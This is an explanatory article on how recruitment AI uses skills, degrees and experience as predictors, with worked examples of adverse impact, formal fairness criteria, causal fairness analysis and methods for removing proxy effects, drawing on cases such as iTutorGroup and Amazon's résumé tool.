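# Skills, education and experience as predictors in recruitment AI: job relevance, group differences and fairness

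## Merit-based and demographic features in hiring tools

Hiring tools are computer programs that help employers find, sort, score or reject job applicants. The simplest ones reject everyone who lacks a specific requirement, such as a driving licence. More complex ones rank new résumés by their similarity to thousands of old ones. Suppliers often defend these programs by saying that they do not use race, sex, age or disability. Workday, a large American seller of personnel software, states that its tools assess applicants only on their qualifications. However, qualifications differ between groups, so a program that uses only skills, degrees and job histories can still pass one group at a much higher rate than another.

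The volume of applications explains much of the demand for AI hiring tools. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2024), a multidisciplinary survey of the field, reports that the average job posting draws more than 100 candidates and cites a count of over 250 AI products for personnel work. Estimates of how many employers use such tools vary with the question asked. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) cites surveys by the Society for Human Resource Management, an American professional body, in which the share of organisations using AI for personnel tasks rose from 26% in 2024 to 43% in 2025. The share using AI to hire is probably somewhat lower, although hiring is the most common use. Filtering by software of any sort is more widespread. The same paper cites a 2021 survey of executives in the United States,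 Britain and Germany, which found that over nine in ten firms with a recruitment management system used it to screen out or rank candidates. In *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026), a hiring experiment, about 42% of the 1,725 people surveyed reported that applicant tracking systems (databases that store and sort applications) handled screening frequently or always, and 20% reported no such use.

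### From an application to a score

Fabris and colleagues divide hiring into sourcing, where employers advertise and search for candidates; screening, where they narrow a large pool to a manageable one; selection, which covers interviews and offers; and the later evaluation of the people hired. Most of the argument about qualifications concerns screening. In *Help Wanted*, a study of products then on the market, Rieke and Bogen (2018) point out that software rarely makes the final decision to hire but often automates rejections.

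A screening tool starts by breaking the application into features. A feature is a piece of information about an applicant that the tool uses to score or rank. From one résumé a program might extract a degree (yes), six years of experience, the word "Python" and a gap of fourteen months between two jobs. It then combines them, in the simplest case by giving each feature x a weight w and adding up:

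score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The employer can set a pass mark or review applicants from the highest score down. The tools differ mainly in where their weights come from.

With a keyword filter, someone in the personnel department decides that the job needs, for example, a licence or five years in the trade, and the program applies that rule to every applicant. Anyone who can see the settings can read the rule and challenge it.

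To train a model, its builders collect records of past applicants or employees (the training data) and label each record with the outcome they care about (the target). A computer then searches for the weights that best reproduce those outcomes. Choosing the target is harder than it sounds. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, gives the example of an employer who wants "good" employees, which could mean those who sell the most or those who are never late. Suppose that poorer people live further from the city centre and are delayed by traffic more often, and that people from immigrant families are poorer on average. A model trained to predict punctuality will then give lower scores to applicants from immigrant families, even where they outperform their colleagues at everything else.

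Many developers train hiring tools to predict past human decisions, since every employer has plenty of those on file. In the 1980s, a British medical school modelled a program for sorting applications on its own earlier admissions. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background because, as Zuiderveen Borgesius recounts, the earlier selectors apparently had. Commercial products can have the same weakness in a milder form. ZipRecruiter, an online job board, invited employers to give applicants a "thumbs up" and then prompted similar jobseekers to apply. Rieke and Bogen cite the company's claim that its matching raised the share of applicants who earned a thumbs up from one in six to one in three. But a thumbs up measures what recruiters like before applicants have done any work, so the increase doesn't show that the tool found better workers.

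Language models, the systems behind chatbots, need no hiring data. An employer can give one a résumé, a job description and an instruction to rate the match. Developers train these models mainly to predict text and follow instructions, so there is no list of features to inspect and no training target tied to the job. Any word in the résumé may affect the rating.

Unlike all of these, scored tests produce new evidence about the applicant. They include skill tests, personality questionnaires, computer games and recorded video interviews that software rates. In a good test, the applicant does something close to the work. However, Fabris and colleagues note that some of the games compare an applicant's play with that of current employees. These games therefore score applicants on how closely they resemble existing staff.

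A protected characteristic is a trait on which the law forbids discrimination, such as race, sex, age or disability. A demographic feature records such a trait directly, as a birth date records age. A merit-based feature is one that an employer or supplier offers as evidence that a person can do the job, such as a tested skill, a degree or past work. A proxy is a feature that carries information about a protected characteristic and can stand in for it in a prediction. Names and spoken languages, among many other features, can be proxies for a migration background. One company that screened résumés found that its model treated the name "Jared" and having played high school lacrosse as strong signs of success. Rieke and Bogen use the case to explain why deleting race and sex from the data does not remove them from the predictions. Most of the problems arise because the same feature can be both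 merit-based and a proxy.

### Validity and adverse impact

Two measurements turn up throughout the dispute, one for how well a feature predicts work and one for how unevenly a procedure selects.

Validity is the correlation between a predictor and later job performance. It runs from 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect prediction). Squaring it gives the share of variation in performance that the predictor accounts for, so a test with a validity of 0.3 accounts for 9% of the variation in workers' performance. Such a test may still be useful when an employer is choosing among hundreds of people, but many individual predictions will be wrong.

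In the United States, the reference text on both measurements is the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, keeps the Guidelines among its regulations. Under the Guidelines, employers can show that a test is valid with evidence that it correlates with important elements of job performance, that its content represents the job, as a typing test does for a typist, or that it measures a characteristic that matters for doing the job well. Evidence good enough to justify a pass mark may be too weak to justify ranking people by the same score. This matters for software that mainly produces ranked lists, and Rieke and Bogen worry that such lists exaggerate trivial differences between similar candidates.

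Fabris and colleagues have a deeper objection to correlation as a test of fairness. "Performance" in these studies often means a supervisor's rating, and they cite research suggesting that stereotypes about competence may lower the ratings of women and black employees. If the ratings are biased, a feature can predict them partly because it carries information about sex or race, and it will still appear valid.

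Adverse impact is a substantially lower selection rate for one group than for another under the same procedure. The usual measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. For example, suppose an employer receives applications from 250 men and 150 women and passes only those with at least five years of experience. If 100 of the men and 42 of the women have that experience, the selection rates are 40% and 28%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.70.

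- Men: 100 ÷ 250 = 40%
- Women: 42 ÷ 150 = 28%
- Impact ratio for women: 28 ÷ 40 = 0.70

Under the four-fifths rule in the Guidelines, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This filter's ratio is below 0.8 even though the filter does not use sex as an input. Six more women, or 48 in total, would have had to pass for the ratio to reach exactly 0.8.

The rule is a rough one, and the Guidelines allow exceptions. A smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if the numbers are very small. If the example had only 25 men and 15 women, of whom 10 men and 4 women passed, the ratio would be 0.67. If one more woman passed, it would be 0.83. The Guidelines cover only race, sex and ethnic group, while age and disability come under other statutes.

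Under the Guidelines, adverse impact does not by itself establish unlawful discrimination, because an employer can answer it with evidence of validity. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) applied the same approach to AI selection tools under Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. The federal government has since turned against the framework. A Justice Department opinion of June 2026 held it inconsistent with Title VII, and the government's personnel office dropped its references to the Guidelines from 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. The EEOC has sent its proposal to rescind the Guidelines to the White House for review, as reported in Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The official timetable, which the National Law Review summarises, put final action in November 2026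 and the effective date in January 2027. If the Guidelines are rescinded, impact ratios will remain in use, since researchers and auditors use them too.

### A birth date and the word "women's"

The clearest case of a demographic feature comes from iTutorGroup, a group of three companies that hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China. According to the lawsuit, as described by the EEOC (2023), the company programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and so turned away more than 200 qualified people. One applicant exposed the rule when she was rejected instantly, applied again with a later birth date and got an interview, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc*. The agency sued in May 2022. In September 2023 a federal court approved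 a settlement of $365,000, which also barred the company from asking for a birth date before making an offer. Norton Rose Fulbright's *US EEOC's first settlement in AI hiring discrimination* notes that iTutorGroup denied all the allegations. Despite that title, the alleged rule needed no artificial intelligence, because it was a simple filter with two age cutoffs, neither of which was a job qualification.

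*Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on five people familiar with the project, describes an experimental tool that rated candidates' résumés from one to five stars. A team at Amazon began building it in 2014 and trained it on résumés the company had received over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical posts were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers edited the programs to neutralise those terms, but this did not guarantee that other terms would not have the same effect. Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. It told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did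 not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

How Amazon's tool treated skills is less well known. The team built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained them to recognise some 50,000 terms from past résumés. The models gave little weight to skills that were common among applicants for computing jobs, such as the ability to write particular programming languages. This makes sense statistically, because a skill that nearly everyone lists cannot distinguish one candidate from another. The models gave more weight to verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which appeared more often on male engineers' résumés, so their scores partly measured how men describe themselves. The tool also often recommended unqualified people, and Dastin's sources describe some results as close to random. The Amazon case is therefore weak evidence about how a merit-based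 tool that worked would behave. A tool that predicted performance well and still favoured men would be harder to judge.

### Qualifications that follow group lines

Most of a résumé belongs somewhere between a birth date and a tested skill.

Employers treat years of experience as a fundamental sign of suitability, but experience also reflects who was hired in the past. Fabris and colleagues note that men and women, and different racial groups, are concentrated in different industries. They also cite field experiments in which employers discriminated against women in male-dominated jobs and against men in female-dominated ones. Someone shut out of a trade ten years ago has less experience in it today, and may do the job less well at first as a result. Experience also rises with age, so a minimum requirement disadvantages younger applicants and a maximum disadvantages older ones.

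Degrees are more relevant to some jobs than to others. A hospital can require surgeons to have a medical degree without defending the requirement, but a warehouse that requires shift supervisors to have a bachelor's degree should have some justification, particularly if the groups in its labour market graduate at different rates.

The name of an applicant's college is also hard to classify as merit-based or demographic, because it may be evidence of ability for some applicants but mainly reveal demographic information about others. Rieke and Bogen observe that many white-collar employers prize elite universities, which children from privileged families attend disproportionately. The name of a women's college, meanwhile, strongly suggests the applicant's sex.

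In a 2026 survey by MyPerfectResume, which sells résumé-writing services, 51% of employers said they used AI to flag "risky" applicants, such as frequent job changers or people with career gaps, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions*. The figure deserves some caution because the firm has an interest in making applicants nervous. Employers may fear that a gap means a person's skills are out of date or that the person will leave again. But people also stop work to have children, nurse a parent or recover from an illness, and a gap of the same length looks the same in the data whatever the reason.

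Listed skills are probably the safest of the five for many jobs, but they are claims in the applicant's own words, and a filter checks whether those words match the job description. In the 2021 survey of executives, 88% agreed that their systems screened out qualified candidates whose résumés did not match the job description exactly. Applicants who know the expected vocabulary have an advantage that may have little to do with how well they can do the job.

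Predictive power alone does not show whether a feature is merit-based or demographic. Rieke and Bogen describe an employer who wanted workers to stay longer and found that distance from home to work predicted this better than any other variable. Distance also correlated strongly with race. The employer had good reason to want workers to stay, but few people would call a short commute a merit. Experience and degrees are more plausibly merits, but they can also differ between groups, which leaves open whether job relevance makes a correlated feature fair to use.

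## Formal definitions of when a correlated feature is fair to use

Researchers in computer science and economics have written definitions of fairness precise enough to test on a table of applicant data. These definitions conflict, so a tool can satisfy one perfectly while failing another.

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job. Half of each group is skilled, meaning able to do the job well. The employer cannot observe skill before hiring but can see who has a degree.

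| | A, skilled | A, unskilled | B, skilled | B, unskilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 45 | 15 | 25 | 5 |
| No degree | 5 | 35 | 25 | 45 |

A hiring tool recommends 50% of degree holders and 10% of other applicants, choosing at random within each set. It has no information about group membership. It recommends 34 of the 100 applicants in group A (30 degree holders and 4 others) and 22 of the 100 in group B (15 degree holders and 7 others). The selection rates are therefore 34% and 22%, and the impact ratio is 0.65.

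The degree is both a merit-based feature and a proxy for membership in group A. Of the 100 skilled applicants, 70 have a degree, compared with 20 of the 100 unskilled applicants, so the correlation between degree and skill is 0.50. The correlation between having a degree and belonging to A is 0.30. Real degrees may predict performance much less well than in this example, as validation studies can show.

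### Criteria that compare rates

In the formulas below, G is the applicant's group, D is 1 for a degree holder, S is 1 for a skilled applicant and R is 1 for a recommendation. P(R = 1 | G = A) is the probability that a member of group A gets a recommendation.

Fairness through unawareness allows the recommendation to be any function R = f(X), provided that the features X do not include G. The tool meets this criterion, as do most commercial products whose suppliers say they ignore race and sex. Xiang (2021), in *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias*, reports that machine-learning researchers widely regard the approach as naive. Even after a developer removes the close proxies, many weak ones can together predict group membership well. A developer who wants to discriminate can also build a model that gives the same results as one that uses the protected characteristic,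 without appearing to depend on it.

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates:

P(R = 1 | G = A) = P(R = 1 | G = B)

The tool fails demographic parity because its selection rates are 34% and 22%. The four-fifths rule is in effect a looser version of this criterion. Demographic parity takes no account of skill, so an employer could meet it by choosing carefully in group A and at random in group B. It can also backfire when a developer imposes it on a model that has no access to group membership. *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra, 2022) cites earlier research on this problem. To equalise selection rates for men and women, such a model may mark down features associated with men, such as short hair or programming skills, which disadvantages women who have them.

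Conditional parity requires equal rates among applicants who have the same value of an allowed feature. If the degree is the allowed feature, the condition is

P(R = 1 | G = A, D = d) = P(R = 1 | G = B, D = d), for d = 0 and d = 1

The tool meets conditional parity exactly, because it recommends 50% of degree holders and 10% of the rest in both groups. Conditional parity formalizes the claim that a tool treats equally qualified people equally. However, a tool that uses only the allowed features will always pass, whatever those features are, so an employer who filtered only by shoe size would meet conditional parity on shoe size.

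Equal opportunity requires equal selection rates among the people who can actually do the job:

P(R = 1 | S = 1, G = A) = P(R = 1 | S = 1, G = B)

Here the tool fails badly.

- Skilled applicants in A: (45 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.1) ÷ 50 = 46%
- Skilled applicants in B: (25 × 0.5 + 25 × 0.1) ÷ 50 = 30%

The gap arises because 45 of the 50 skilled people in A have a degree, but only 25 of the 50 in B do. The tool also fails a stricter criterion, equalised odds, which additionally requires equal recommendation rates among unskilled applicants (22% and 14%). To raise the rate for B's skilled applicants to 46% while still recommending half of the degree holders, the tool would have to recommend 42% of B's applicants without degrees instead of 10%. It would then need G as an input and would no longer meet conditional parity.

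A perfect skills test would pass every skilled applicant and nobody else. It would recommend 50 people from each group, satisfying both demographic parity and equal opportunity. But it would fail conditional parity on the degree, because it would pass 75% of A's degree holders compared with 83% of B's, and 12.5% of A's applicants without degrees compared with 36% of B's. An auditor who checks only conditional parity will approve the degree filter and reject the better test.

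The employer could also argue that its recommendations are equally accurate for both groups, since 23 of the 34 people recommended from A are skilled, as are 15 of the 22 from B, or about 68% in each case. Statisticians call this predictive parity. Xiang recounts how the makers of COMPAS, an American program that rates defendants' risk of reoffending, relied on it in their defence. Journalists had found that the program wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk about twice as often as white ones. Mathematicians then proved that no imperfect score can in general satisfy both sides' criteria when the groups differ in how often the outcome occurs. That proof does not apply to the degree filter, because half of each group is skilled. The filter fails B's skilled applicants because the degree is a poorer record of skill in B, and better evidence of skill would narrow the gap.

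Equal opportunity is probably the most attractive of these criteria for hiring, but it is the hardest to check. An employer learns whether applicants were skilled only if it hires them, and often only from supervisors' ratings, which may be biased. Unawareness, demographic parity and conditional parity need no information about performance, which may partly explain their popularity.

### Causal diagrams and counterfactual fairness

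None of these criteria depends on why fewer members of B have degrees. A causal diagram can represent an assumption about the reason. Each variable is a point, an arrow runs from a cause to its effect, and the arrows never form a loop.

The standard example comes from graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, give the figures: the university accepted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Within departments the gap vanished, and in some it slightly favoured women, because women applied more often to departments with many applicants per place. Hiring has the same structure if one replaces the department with a field of study. Suppose that an employer prefers engineering graduates, and that women study engineering less often than men. The diagram then has two routes from sex to hiring:

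- sex → field of study → hiring
- sex → hiring

The lower route represents an employer who treats a female engineer and a male engineer differently. In equations, field = f(sex) and hiring = g(sex, field), with other causes left out. To find the direct effect, an analyst fixes the field, for example by supposing that everyone studied engineering, and works out how hiring would change if the applicants' sex changed. Researchers call this imagined change an intervention and write it as do(sex = female). It differs from selecting the women in a dataset because everything apart from sex that influences field and hiring stays the same.

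Counterfactual fairness asks whether the same applicant would get the same result if he or she had belonged to the other group. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) credits the definition to Kusner and colleagues. In symbols, for an applicant with features x and group g,

P(R = 1 under do(G = A) | X = x, G = g) = P(R = 1 under do(G = B) | X = x, G = g)

Changing an applicant's group also changes everything that group membership influences, including the degree. In the pool of 200, assume that group affects the chance of a degree but not skill, and that anyone who gets a degree as a member of B would also have got one as a member of A. Then 30 of B's 70 applicants without degrees would have had one in A (20 of them skilled), and their chance of a recommendation would have been 50% instead of 10%. That amounts to 12 more recommendations, the whole gap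 between B's 22 and A's 34. The tool is counterfactually unfair to those 30 people, though nobody could identify them.

Path-specific effects divide a gap of this kind by route. Let R_B be the recommendation an applicant would get as a member of B, and R_A the recommendation as a member of A. A third quantity, R_A,D(B), is the recommendation for someone moved to A who keeps the degree status that he or she would have had in B. With averages over all applicants:

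- total effect = R_A − R_B = 34% − 22% = 12 points
- direct effect = R_A,D(B) − R_B = 22% − 22% = 0
- indirect effect = R_A − R_A,D(B) = 34% − 22% = 12 points

All 12 points pass through the degree. The tool is unacceptable under counterfactual fairness. Under path-specific fairness, which *Causal Evidentiary Governance* traces to work by Chiappa, the institution decides which routes are admissible, and the tool passes if the institution admits the route through the degree.

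### Resolving variables and proxies

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) introduced terms for this choice. A resolving variable is one that the protected characteristic influences in a way "that we accept as non-discriminatory". A tool shows unresolved discrimination if any causal path leads from the characteristic to the decision without passing through a resolving variable. If field of study is resolving, the employer who prefers engineers does not show unresolved discrimination, but the one who treats male and female engineers differently does.

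A proxy, in their scheme, is also something that the protected characteristic influences, but one that the modeller thinks should have no effect on the decision. A name is one of their examples. Formally, a tool is free of proxy discrimination if setting the proxy P to any value p or p′ leaves the distribution of scores unchanged:

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′))

The two concepts have opposite defaults. Under what Kilbertus and colleagues call the sceptical view, every route from the characteristic to the decision is suspect unless a resolving variable justifies it. Under the benevolent view, every route is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy. The default matters most for features that nobody has labelled as a resolving variable or a proxy. An unlabelled gap between jobs, for example, counts against a tool under the sceptical view but is acceptable under the benevolent one.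 A résumé can produce hundreds of such features, so the default may decide more cases than the labels do.

Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that counts alone cannot show whether using a feature is fair. They compare two imaginary worlds, adapted from earlier work by Hardt, Price and Srebro. In the first, the protected characteristic influences a feature X₁, which alone determines the target. In the second, the characteristic influences the target directly, the target influences a feature X₂, and X₁ is X₂ with the characteristic added. With suitable numbers, both worlds generate identical data, and X₁ is the most accurate score in both. Yet using X₁ is fair in the first world, if X₁ is a resolving variable, and discriminatory in the second, where X₁ includes the characteristic itself. The exact match requires a coincidence that statisticians often assume does not occur, although Kilbertus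 and colleagues argue that it arises naturally when people design predictors.

Their paper includes a method for removing a proxy's influence. Take attendance at a private college as the proxy and the number of internships as an ordinary feature. Deleting the college from the data does not help if private colleges arrange internships for their students, because the internship count then carries the college's influence into the score. If a private college adds β internships on average, the corrected score is

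score = λ × (internships − β × private college)

where λ is the weight that training assigns. With β = 2, the tool subtracts two internships from every private-college graduate. It needs to know who went to a private college in order to do this, so removing a proxy's influence may require using the proxy. The estimate of β is also difficult. If members of A attend private colleges more often and also get internships through family contacts, a simple comparison of averages will exaggerate what the colleges do. To remove unresolved discrimination from a feature, the developer needs the protected characteristic itself. Without it, Kilbertus and colleagues find no principled option except to drop the feature, along with any legitimate information in it.

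*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) describes algorithms that detect proxies in trained models and remove them. For models that add up weighted features, *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* defines a proxy as a component that correlates closely with the protected characteristic and has a causal influence on the output. The degree in the pool correlates at 0.30 with group and determines every applicant's chances, so it might well count as a proxy, depending on the threshold. A surname with the same correlation would count equally. These methods can find features that deserve attention, but they do not distinguish a correlated qualification from a correlated feature that is irrelevant to the job.

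The legal article *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) proposes comparing tools, which avoids the need for a threshold. Under this proposal, an employer with two algorithms that achieve the same goal should favour the one that uses fewer proxies for race or other protected characteristics. Among equally accurate tools, this means the one with the "weakest total proxy power". The comparison requires a second tool, and it gives no guidance when the more accurate tool also uses more proxies.

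### Business-necessity variables in recent work

Recent papers mostly keep Kilbertus's structure and borrow a term from American employment law, "business necessity", for the permitted variables. *FairPFN* (2025) attributes the idea to Plečko and Bareinboim and illustrates it with a research company that hires people with doctorates. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) calls the permitted variables "admissible" and gives the example of a strength test for a physically demanding job. It uses a criterion called interventional fairness, which requires equal predictions for the groups once an intervention has set the admissible features to the same values:

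P(R | do(G = A), do(D = d)) = P(R | do(G = B), do(D = d))

This criterion is conditional parity with interventions in place of observed values. *CausalPre* (2025) gives a test for a related criterion, justifiable fairness, which a classifier meets if every route from the protected characteristic to the outcome contains at least one admissible attribute. The degree filter passes this test once someone declares the degree admissible, even though it still recommends 46% of skilled applicants in group A and 30% in group B.

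Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, applied the division most directly to hiring. They generated 60,884 artificial résumés for five occupations from American population statistics, so that education and experience varied with sex, race and age roughly as they do among real workers. They classed education level and years of experience as business necessity, and name and state of residence as redlining, a term for banks' practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. Language models, some of which could also read images, scored each résumé from 0 to 100 for its fit with a job description. The researchers then estimated how much of the effect of sex or race on the scores passed through each set of features, in 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and protected characteristic.

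In 53 of the 120, both routes had a significant effect. In 6, the difference came only through education and experience, and in another 6 only through names and addresses. There were also 6 in which direct and indirect effects roughly cancelled, so an auditor who compared only average scores would have missed them. The models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the proportions may not hold for current ones.

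In 49 of the 80 combinations where the résumés gave no explicit demographic information, sex or race had a direct effect on the score, meaning one that bypassed both routes. The résumé text depended only on the variables the team had listed, so sex could reach the score only through something on the page, most obviously a first name. Yu and colleagues suggest that the models infer the characteristic from names or education. Their method also merges rare categories into broader ones, so some of the "direct" effect probably comes from names that the merged categories could not capture. The finding is good evidence that demographic information affects the scores, but weaker evidence of how it does so. The team has not yet tested whether its method recovers deliberately planted biases.

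Even with an agreed diagram, data cannot always determine these effects. According to *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), effects along selected business-necessity routes can be calculated if the permitted set meets certain conditions, and otherwise need stronger assumptions. The paper assumes that people keep their rank when their circumstances change, so an applicant near the top of B in education would also be near the top of A. This assumption is convenient, but nobody can check it for an individual. The calculation above, in which nobody lost a degree by moving from B to A, relied on a similar assumption.

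Grabowicz and colleagues make the more practical objection that labelling a route as fair doesn't limit how much influence can pass along it. Giving a degree some weight may be justified, but a model can give it far too much.

### How deleting the group inflates a degree's weight

Suppose the employer has old ratings of the 200 applicants and wants a model that reproduces them. The managers who gave the ratings awarded 5 points for a degree and 10 points for belonging to A. With G = 1 for A and 0 for B,

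rating = 5D + 10G

A linear model fitted to both variables recovers the 5 and the 10 exactly. The developer sees the weight on group, deletes the group column and fits the model again. The only feature left is whether a person has a degree, so its new weight is the average rating of people with a degree minus the average rating of people without one.

- Degree: 60 people from A rated 15 and 30 from B rated 5, average 11.67
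- No degree: 40 people from A rated 10 and 70 from B rated 0, average 3.64
- Weight on the degree: 11.67 − 3.64 = 8.03

The degree has gained about 3 points that have nothing to do with education. The general formula shows where they come from:

weight = 5 + 10 × (share of A among degree holders − share of A among the rest)
= 5 + 10 × (60/90 − 40/110) = 8.03

Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. If the groups held degrees at the same rate, the bracket would be zero and the weight would stay at 5. The more strongly a feature correlates with the missing characteristic, the more of the old prejudice it absorbs. Xiang gives the example of a model that predicts deaths from patients' body weight but has no data on sex. If women in the data die less often and weigh less, the model will overstate the importance of body weight.

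In a model with one feature, the error does not change the order of applicants, because degree holders rank first whether the weight is 5 or 8. With more than one feature, it can. Suppose the managers also gave 7 points for relevant experience, and experience is unrelated to both degree and group, so its weight stays at 7. An experienced applicant without a degree should then rank above an inexperienced graduate, by 7 to 5. When the group is deleted, the degree's weight rises to 8 and the graduate ranks higher, by 8 to 7. The developer removed the group to make the model fairer, but this hurt experienced people without degrees, who are disproportionately from B.

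When a model is trained without a protected characteristic, a correlated feature can gain weight even if it had no influence on past decisions. *Fair and explainable machine learning under current legal frameworks* (Grabowicz, 2022), a plain summary of the research, describes a company whose past hiring decisions depended partly on race and not at all on whether the applicant's college was public or private. A model trained without race starts to use the type of college because it is associated with race. In simulations by Grabowicz and colleagues, a feature that did have a legitimate influence also gained weight, and its weight rose steadily as they increased its correlation with the deleted characteristic.

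### Fitting with the group and scoring without it

The remedy is to estimate the contribution of group membership when training the model and then remove it from everyone's predictions. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed such a method and illustrated it with data from an American system for profiling unemployed workers. Grabowicz and colleagues generalised it as the "marginal interventional mixture".

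In the example, the developer first fits the model with the group included and gets 5D + 10G. To score applicants, the tool then gives everyone the same value of G. Half the pool belongs to A, so the average value is 0.5, and

score = 5D + 10 × 0.5 = 5D + 5

The degree is again worth 5 points, and no applicant's score depends on their own group. For models that are not simple sums, the developer runs each applicant through the model once as a member of each group and averages the predictions, weighted by group size. *Learning from Discriminatory Training Data* (2019) instead searches for the weights that give the smallest error. In a linear model, the choice of weights only raises or lowers all scores by the same amount.

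The method makes predictions somewhat less accurate when measured against the old ratings. In the example, the average squared error is 22.7 for the model with the group deleted and 25 for the corrected one. But those ratings include 10 points for belonging to A, so part of the corrected model's error comes from not reproducing the managers' prejudice. The ratings do not show whether it predicts actual work better or worse.

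Pope and Sydnor compared their method with banning the disputed variables outright, and reported that theirs keeps predictive accuracy while eliminating proxy effects. Grabowicz and colleagues compared theirs with several other fairness methods on public datasets about reoffending, credit and income. Most of the other methods produced smaller gaps between groups, but they did so by using the protected characteristic or changing the influence of correlated features, and they were significantly less accurate. None of the datasets concerned hiring, and all the models were simple logistic regressions, so the result is only suggestive for a résumé screener.

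The correction leaves much of the inequality in place. Group A's average score is 2.4 points higher than B's when the group variable is deleted, and 1.5 points higher after the correction, because A still has twice as many degree holders. If the employer then sets a pass mark that only degree holders reach, 60 people from A and 30 from B pass, and the impact ratio is 0.5. An employer who wants equal pass rates, or equal chances for skilled applicants from both groups, needs a different method.

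The correction also doesn't help if the 5 points are unjust. Grabowicz and colleagues discuss a lender that relies on applicants' salaries when discrimination has depressed some of them. The lender should estimate what each salary would have been without discrimination before correcting the lending model. They warn that a company could skip the first step, by accident or on purpose, and end up with a certified model that still discriminates. In hiring, the equivalent first step would be to adjust years of experience for past exclusion from a trade, but few employers have the data to do this.

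The remedy also needs the group membership of the people in the training data, though not of new applicants. The courts must decide whether an employer may lawfully use protected data for this. Some developers guess the characteristic from other data instead, which Xiang warns against. If a developer uses postcodes to stand in for race, a correction may help minority applicants in mostly minority districts but harm minority applicants who live elsewhere. Prince and Schwarcz, writing in the *Iowa Law Review*, list possible rules that include requiring models that isolate the predictive power of "non-suspect variables". Developers would find this rule hard to follow without data on protected characteristics, and the list also includes mandatory collection of that data.

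### Who decides which variables are resolving

The causal approach depends entirely on the labels, which do not come from the mathematics. Kilbertus's thesis, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), describes the labelling as "deliberate judgment calls" by modellers and other interested people. Yu and colleagues similarly call their own division one plausible choice among several.

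In the pool of 200, much depends on the judgement. Universities may have turned away qualified members of B, or members of B may have preferred apprenticeships that teach the same skills. The table and the arrow from group to degree would be the same in both cases, yet many people would accept the degree as a resolving variable only if the difference came from choice. Grabowicz and colleagues cite research in which people tended to see features as fair when they regarded them as voluntary, and give department choice at Berkeley as an example. But choices have causes too, and Fabris and colleagues note in their survey that people often acquire stereotypes about work at an early age, which affect what they expect of themselves.

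*Causal Humility* (2026) responds by proposing that analysts publish the disagreement in a "Causal Card", which records the diagrams they considered, their assumptions and the variables that remain contested. Its worked example uses American census data on income and lists both years of education and occupation as contested. Yu and colleagues, by contrast, classed education as permitted for all five jobs they studied.

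Defenders of the causal approach can fairly reply that employers make this judgement anyway. A company that feeds degrees into a ranking tool has already decided that degrees are acceptable, usually without writing down why, and a diagram at least gives critics something to dispute. That is a good reason to draw diagrams, but an employer could still label every profitable feature as resolving, so some check from outside the diagram seems necessary. Equal opportunity is the obvious check in the pool, because 25 skilled people in B have no degree and are easily overlooked once the degree is labelled "resolving". If a short skills test could find them at reasonable cost, the case for relying on the degree would be weak even if everyone agreed that the difference in degrees was not discriminatory.

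### Whether sex or race can be separated from its effects

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection is more fundamental, because it would apply even if everyone agreed on the labels. Causal diagrams rely on modularity, the assumption that an analyst can change one arrow and leave the others as they were. To calculate the direct effect of sex on hiring, the analyst supposes that women studied engineering as often as men but that being a woman otherwise meant what it means now. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that this makes sense, because they hold that many of the supposed effects of sex, including which subjects people expect women to study, are part of what sex is as a social category.

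They explain the point with religion. Going to Mass and believing in the resurrection are part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, rather than effects of being Catholic. One Catholic may skip Mass, but if all Catholics attended synagogue on Saturdays, it would be odd to go on measuring the effects of the same religion. In the same way, they write, "math is a male-y thing", and if it were not, sex would mean something different.

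A second argument concerns why discrimination is wrong. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is being irrational and unkind, but this is not discrimination in the serious sense, because earlobes have no social significance. If society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and towards the humanities, rejecting them would become the kind of act that the law is concerned with. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann therefore argue that the direct effect matters because of the social patterns that a causal analyst sets aside as indirect effects, and they conclude that there is little justification for dividing the two. If they are right, calling field of study a resolving variable assumes an answer to the question in dispute, because it treats part of the category as something outside it.

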